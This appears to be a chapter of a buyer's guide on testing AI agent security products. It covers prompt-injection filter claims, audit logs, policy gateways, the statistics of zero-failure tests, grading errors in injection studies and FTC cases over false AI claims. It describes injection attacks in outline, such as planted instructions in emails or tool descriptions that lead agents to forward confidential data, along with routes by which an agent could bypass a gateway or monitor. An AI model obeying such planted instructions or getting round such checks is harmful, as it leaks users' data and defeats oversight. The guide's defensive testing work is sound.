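| "Blocks 99% of prompt injections" | Future attacks resemble the test set, and the runtime acts on every alert | The test set, with miss and false-block rates at the same setting | Run planted instructions and ordinary emails through the production settings | New kinds of attack, and work lost to false blocks |
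| "Tamper-proof audit trail" | Every relevant action reaches the log, and someone outside the vendor keeps a copy | How customers verify an export, and who holds the signing keys | Compare known actions with the log, then alter a copy of an export | Actions that never reached the log, and entries that nobody reads |
| "The agent cannot bypass our policy" | The agent has no other route and no other credential | A list of routes and credentials, and the default when no rule matches | Submit requests that the policy must refuse | Routes that someone adds later, and mistakes in the policy |
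| "Verified agents only" | The check covers more than a name, and other systems refuse unverified agents | What the platform verifies, and against whose records | Send a request from an unregistered test agent | A verified agent that does the wrong thing |
| "SOC 2 certified" | The report covers this product and a recent period | The full Type II report, with exceptions and the customer's duties | Check the auditor's licence and whether the company performs those duties | Whatever the audit left out, including how agents behave |

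### The claims as vendors write them

The security company CrowdStrike advertises 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks" for its Falcon Guardian product. Lakera's *AI Agent Security Data Sheet* gives 99.8% "detection accuracy" and a false positive rate under 0.5%, which is more useful because it covers both kinds of error. But "accuracy" usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. If one message in 1,000 contains an attack, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. A buyer should ask whether Lakera's 99.8% is the share of attacks caught.

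Lakera's *AI Agent Security Evaluation*, a guide for buyers, qualifies the false-positive figure by saying that customers "typically" see a rate below 0.5% at production scale and after calibration. The guide also advises buyers to measure both rates themselves, using the policy they intend to run in production. This is good advice, and the data sheet doesn't include it.

On another page, CrowdStrike promises to "stop prompt injection" and cites research on more than 180 known techniques. That research can't show how the product handles techniques nobody has recorded yet. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" these attacks and recommends vendors who understand how their product reduces them. He argues that no product can remove the risk entirely,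 and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Lakera makes a suitably limited claim in its *AI Agent Security Overview*, which describes the product as "one layer" and says that other parts of security depend on how customers build and configure their agents.

CrowdStrike writes that "comprehensive runtime logs provide audit trails" for compliance and forensics. It doesn't promise here that nobody can alter the logs, but by calling them "comprehensive" it claims that they are complete, which is harder to establish. A vendor that relies on hash chains and signatures should write "tamper-evident" instead of "tamper-proof".

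AWS claims that its gateway provides a checkpoint "the LLM can't circumvent", and it properly limits this claim to tool traffic routed through the gateway. A vendor that writes "the agent cannot bypass our policy" without such a limit is also vouching for routes and credentials that the customer controls.

When a vendor promises "verified agents only", the buyer first has to find out what the vendor verifies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found that only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests so that a site can check them against a published key. Developers published stable names and network addresses for seven of the agents, and six agents used settings that make their traffic look like a person's browser. A website that accepted only signed requests would have turned away nearly all of these agents, so a site that advertises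 "verified agents" and admits many of them is probably using a weaker check.

Claims about registries need the same scrutiny. Microsoft advertises "a complete view of all agents in your organization", then lists agents built with its own platforms, agents from partners, and "any agents you register yourself". The list fairly describes what the registry covers, but the view is complete only if someone registers all the other agents the organization uses.

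Future AGI, which sells guardrails, describes its product as "SOC 2 Type II + HIPAA + GDPR + CCPA certified". HIPAA, GDPR and CCPA are laws on health data and privacy, so a buyer should ask who assessed compliance with each and what the assessor examined.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the company plants instructions in 300 test emails and the filter catches them all. If the filter misses a share p of such attacks, the chance of a perfect result in n independent tests is

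(1 − p)ⁿ.

A filter that misses 1% of attacks has about a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 attacks in a test. Statisticians commonly rule out a rate if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time, which they call 95% confidence. By that standard, a perfect result on 300 attacks rules out miss rates above about 1%, but not a rate of 0.9%. For a test of n attacks with no misses, the limit is roughly 3/n.

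A buyer needs 299 tests without a miss to support, at 95% confidence, a claim that a filter catches 99% of attacks, and about 1,500 to support a claim of 99.8%. A single miss in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Disproving a claim takes far fewer tests. If a filter catches 99% of attacks, the chance that it misses five or more out of 100 is about 0.3%, so five misses are good evidence that the claim is false for attacks of that kind.

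The tests have to be independent. Sending the same email 300 times to a filter that always gives the same answer amounts to one test. In the Trajectory Labs study, none of the 720 attempts on a given Claude model succeeded with Anthropic's judge switched on, but they came from only 72 scenarios. The upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios count. The right figure depends on how much the repeated attempts differed.

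The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. A test with three hundred short English emails provides little evidence about how an agent will handle instructions hidden in a long German contract, and an attacker can choose a kind of attack the company didn't test.

### Both error rates, and whether the work gets done

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report both error rates for four products, including their own company's DKnownAI Guard.

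| Product | Harmful prompts caught (of 852) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

The company's own product comes first on both measures, but it wrongly blocked just one fewer harmless prompt than AWS's did. With only 166 harmless prompts in the test, a product that blocked 16 of them could easily have a true rate of false blocks from 6% to 15%.

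The harmless prompts all came from public collections of attacks, and Li and colleagues relabelled them as harmless after reviewing them by hand. The products would probably block a smaller share of ordinary messages than of these borderline cases. This is one reason the table doesn't disprove Lakera's claim of under 0.5% false positives.

Li and colleagues also decided what counted as a block. They counted any harm score above zero for Azure, but only high-confidence results for Lakera. Other choices could have changed the ranking. The choice of attacks matters even more. AWS's product caught 87.2% of attacks in this test, but only 5.7% in *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, which another competitor published.

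Neither error rate measures whether the agent still does its job, and an agent that cannot complete most tasks will also fail at the attacker's, as happened with one gateway in GatewayBench. A buyer therefore also needs to know what share of ordinary tasks the agent completes and how the vendor measured it. In their tests of a coding agent, Singh and Srinivasa counted an upload task as complete only if the agent had saved the right file and the report had arrived at its destination. In 14 runs the file was correct but the report never arrived, so checking only the file would have counted these runs as successes.

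### What a report on a checkpoint should contain

Ray sets four minimum requirements for anyone who reports results on a checkpoint.

1. State the policy language, the yes-or-no questions the checkpoint can ask, and the data it trusts. For the payments assistant's daily cap, the trusted data includes the date.
2. Give the miss and false-block rates the checkpoint is meant to achieve, rather than only an AUC.
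3. State whether the agent can tell that something blocked it, and run the same tasks with and without the checkpoint to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.
4. For any statistical guarantee, describe the examples used for calibration, explain why future violations should resemble them, and state how far an attacker could raise the miss rate.

A buyer can make the second requirement a condition of purchase. Ray's example is a miss rate of at most 5%, with at most 10% of harmless actions blocked.

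The third requirement also matters after the purchase. If blocking changes what an agent does next, test results at one threshold are reliable only for that threshold, so a customer who later makes the filter stricter should run the tests again.

### When the grading depends on the label

Even a vendor that meets all four requirements may have graded its tests badly. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found this problem in their own research. They gave four small open-weight models tasks with simulated tools, such as one that reads internal notes and one that sends messages. The tool descriptions were normal in some runs and included an added instruction to forward confidential content in others. Software graded each run.

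The software recorded successful attacks only in runs with the added instruction, but this result was misleading because the software used the presence of that instruction as one of its grading criteria. When the instruction was present, an agent that did exactly what the user had asked could receive the grade "attack success" simply because it had used two tools, while the same behaviour in a run with normal descriptions counted as harmless.

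Ahmed and Abbas then wrote new grading rules that considered only what each agent was allowed to do and what it did. Of 70 runs that the old software had graded as successful or attempted attacks, 58 turned out to be authorised work. Three real leaks of protected data remained, along with one message to a recipient the agent had no permission to contact. (These counts cover distinct requests, not repeats.)

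Repeating the experiment would not have revealed the fault. Ahmed and Abbas had kept fingerprints of their files and complete records of the runs, and their software had passed its own tests. They wrote that reproducibility "made the error exactly reproducible". However, they later used the records to find and correct the error.

The audit turned up three more problems that a buyer could look for in a vendor's results:

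- The records named a defence for each run, but these settings changed nothing that the models received or did. The runs therefore couldn't show whether any defence worked.
- In 84 of 180 distinct requests, the model's output didn't meet the technical requirements for grading. This included all 45 requests to one model. If the software had counted these as resisted attacks, that model would have looked perfectly safe.
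- The experiment had 10,200 runs, but most were exact repeats. They came from 180 distinct requests, based on only 15 different tasks.

The zero-failure calculation depends on the number of distinct tasks. If a vendor reported 10,200 runs of this kind without a failure, the formula would put the limit at 0.03% if every run were counted, but at 18% if 15 independent tasks were counted instead.

Ahmed and Abbas recommend grading the record of an agent's actions twice, changing only the label that says whether the agent was under attack. If the grade changes, the grading is faulty. Passing this check doesn't prove that the grading is right. Two reviewers who didn't know the labels agreed with each other on all 96 gradable requests, but disagreed with the new grading rules on four. Their audit covers one experiment, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A buyer can ask the vendor for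 a sample of complete records without labels and have an employee judge from the actions alone which attacks succeeded.

### What vendors publish

Buyers will usually have to ask for this evidence. The AI Agent Index is probably the best guide to what companies disclose about their agents. Its latest edition covers products available at the end of 2025, including 13 business platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. It does not rate separate gateways or filters.

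Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents, such as test results, known incidents and protective measures. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The business platforms had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. For 25 agents, the company had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23, the researchers found no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

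These figures measure disclosure, and a company may run good tests that it doesn't publish. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but according to the AI Agent Index website, companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30. A customer with a large contract may well get more answers, particularly under a confidentiality agreement.

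Business platforms mostly present safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, lists certifications for its Breeze agents and mentions a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but publishes neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop a running agent in four products, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Before deployment, a buyer should check whether they can stop a single agent.

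### Acceptance tests on the customer's own system

Four tests cover most of what a platform is supposed to do. The company should run them in a separate test environment, with invented personal data and the bank's test service, or with very small payments between its own accounts. It should also get permission from the vendor and the bank, since an unannounced test can look like an attack.

The first test is to perform known actions and compare them with the log. An employee has the agent carry out twenty actions, writes down the time of each, and later looks for them in the log. The test should include administrative changes, such as publishing a new version of the agent or turning off its conversation log. Datadog found gaps in Copilot Studio's log this way. Each log entry should show which agent acted and for whom.

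If the vendor promises that customers can detect tampering, the employee can change an amount in one copy of an exported log and delete the last entry from another. The vendor's verification tool should report both changes. The employee can also trigger a harmless alert and time how long it takes someone to respond.

Next, the company submits requests that the platform must refuse, together with similar ones that it must allow. An exact rule should give the same answer every time, so the choice of cases matters more than their number. With a daily cap of 10,000 euros per account, these would be useful:

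| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 euros to an approved account | Allow |
| 10,000.01 euros to an approved account | Refuse |
| 6,000 euros, then 5,000 to the same account in a new session | Allow the first, refuse the second |
| 100 euros to an account that isn't in the supplier file | Refuse |
| 100 euros to an approved account, the next day | Allow |

Earlier payments count toward the total, so each case needs a fresh account or day, except where the table combines two payments.

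For a judge, the company needs many varied examples instead, and the zero-failure calculation applies. Lakera's guide suggests planting an instruction in a tool's response to see whether the product flags it, and confirming that it doesn't flag a tool call that fits the task. A flag only helps if the runtime acts on it, so the company should also check the bank's record to see whether the payment went through. Independent checks can miss failures too. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's smaller studies, their detector missed three leaks, which they found only when they re-examined the saved data.

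The third test is to revoke a credential and time the effect. The assistant makes a harmless request every five seconds, such as a balance enquiry, while an employee revokes its access. The delay is the time from the revocation to the last successful request. If the system accepts tokens until they expire, revoking access immediately after the assistant has received a new token shows the worst case. The employee should repeat the test with a payment waiting for approval, because the platform might still release it after the revocation.

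Finally, the company switches the checkpoint off and submits a payment that the policy would normally allow. If the payment fails, the platform blocks work it can't check. This is safer for payments, but an outage at the vendor will also stop the company from paying suppliers through the assistant. If the payment goes through, either the platform is set to allow everything during an outage, or the assistant has a route around the gateway. The company has to find out which, because changing the settings would fix only the first.

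The same test should cover partial failures, such as a judge that doesn't answer in time or a log that can't accept new entries. After the restart, the employee should submit another payment to an account that has already reached its daily cap. If the payment goes through, the gateway has lost its running totals.

A good result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. The company should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, the policy or the tools, and at intervals in between. The vendor can change its product without telling customers, and a repaired fault can return, as one did in Copilot Studio's log.

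### When a claim is false

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. One such case involved Workado, which sold a detector for AI-written text, a product much like a judge. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC's investigation found it was 53% accurate, according to the law firm Benesch. An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The FTC alleged in its complaint that Workado had promoted the detector for general use, although the company had trained or adjusted its model to classify only academic writing. Injection filters can have a similar problem, doing well on one kind of text and badly on another.

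The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such a product works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. A buyer can apply the same standard to any vendor by asking for the evidence behind a percentage and checking that it predates the advertisement.

In an earlier case, the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about its AI-powered weapons-screening system. Everything-PR reports that the November 2024 settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

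The agency has continued to bring such cases in 2026. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of 930,000 dollars over an advertising service called "Active Listening". The FTC alleged that the firms told customers the service used AI to target advertisements based on conversations picked up by smart devices, and that it in fact used no voice data and consisted of resold email lists. In October, a federal court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics at the request of the FTC (2026), which accuses the company of misleading victims of sexual blackmail into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. That case concerns a security service rather than an AI product, and the court has not yet made a final decision.

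*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC now regulates AI more narrowly than it did under the previous administration. The agency avoids restricting AI tools merely because somebody might misuse them, which is why it set aside an earlier order against the writing tool Rytr in December 2025. It still acts against false statements about what a product can do. Under a policy statement it proposed in July 2026, wrong outputs alone don't necessarily break the law, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely they are. By that reasoning, a vendor isn't necessarily in legal trouble when its filter misses an attack, but it could be if it invented the filter's miss rate.

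None of these cases involves an agent platform, and such orders often do little for customers who have already lost money. Workado paid no financial penalty. A buyer who depends on a particular figure should have it written into the contract, along with the test set, the settings and the remedy if the product falls short.
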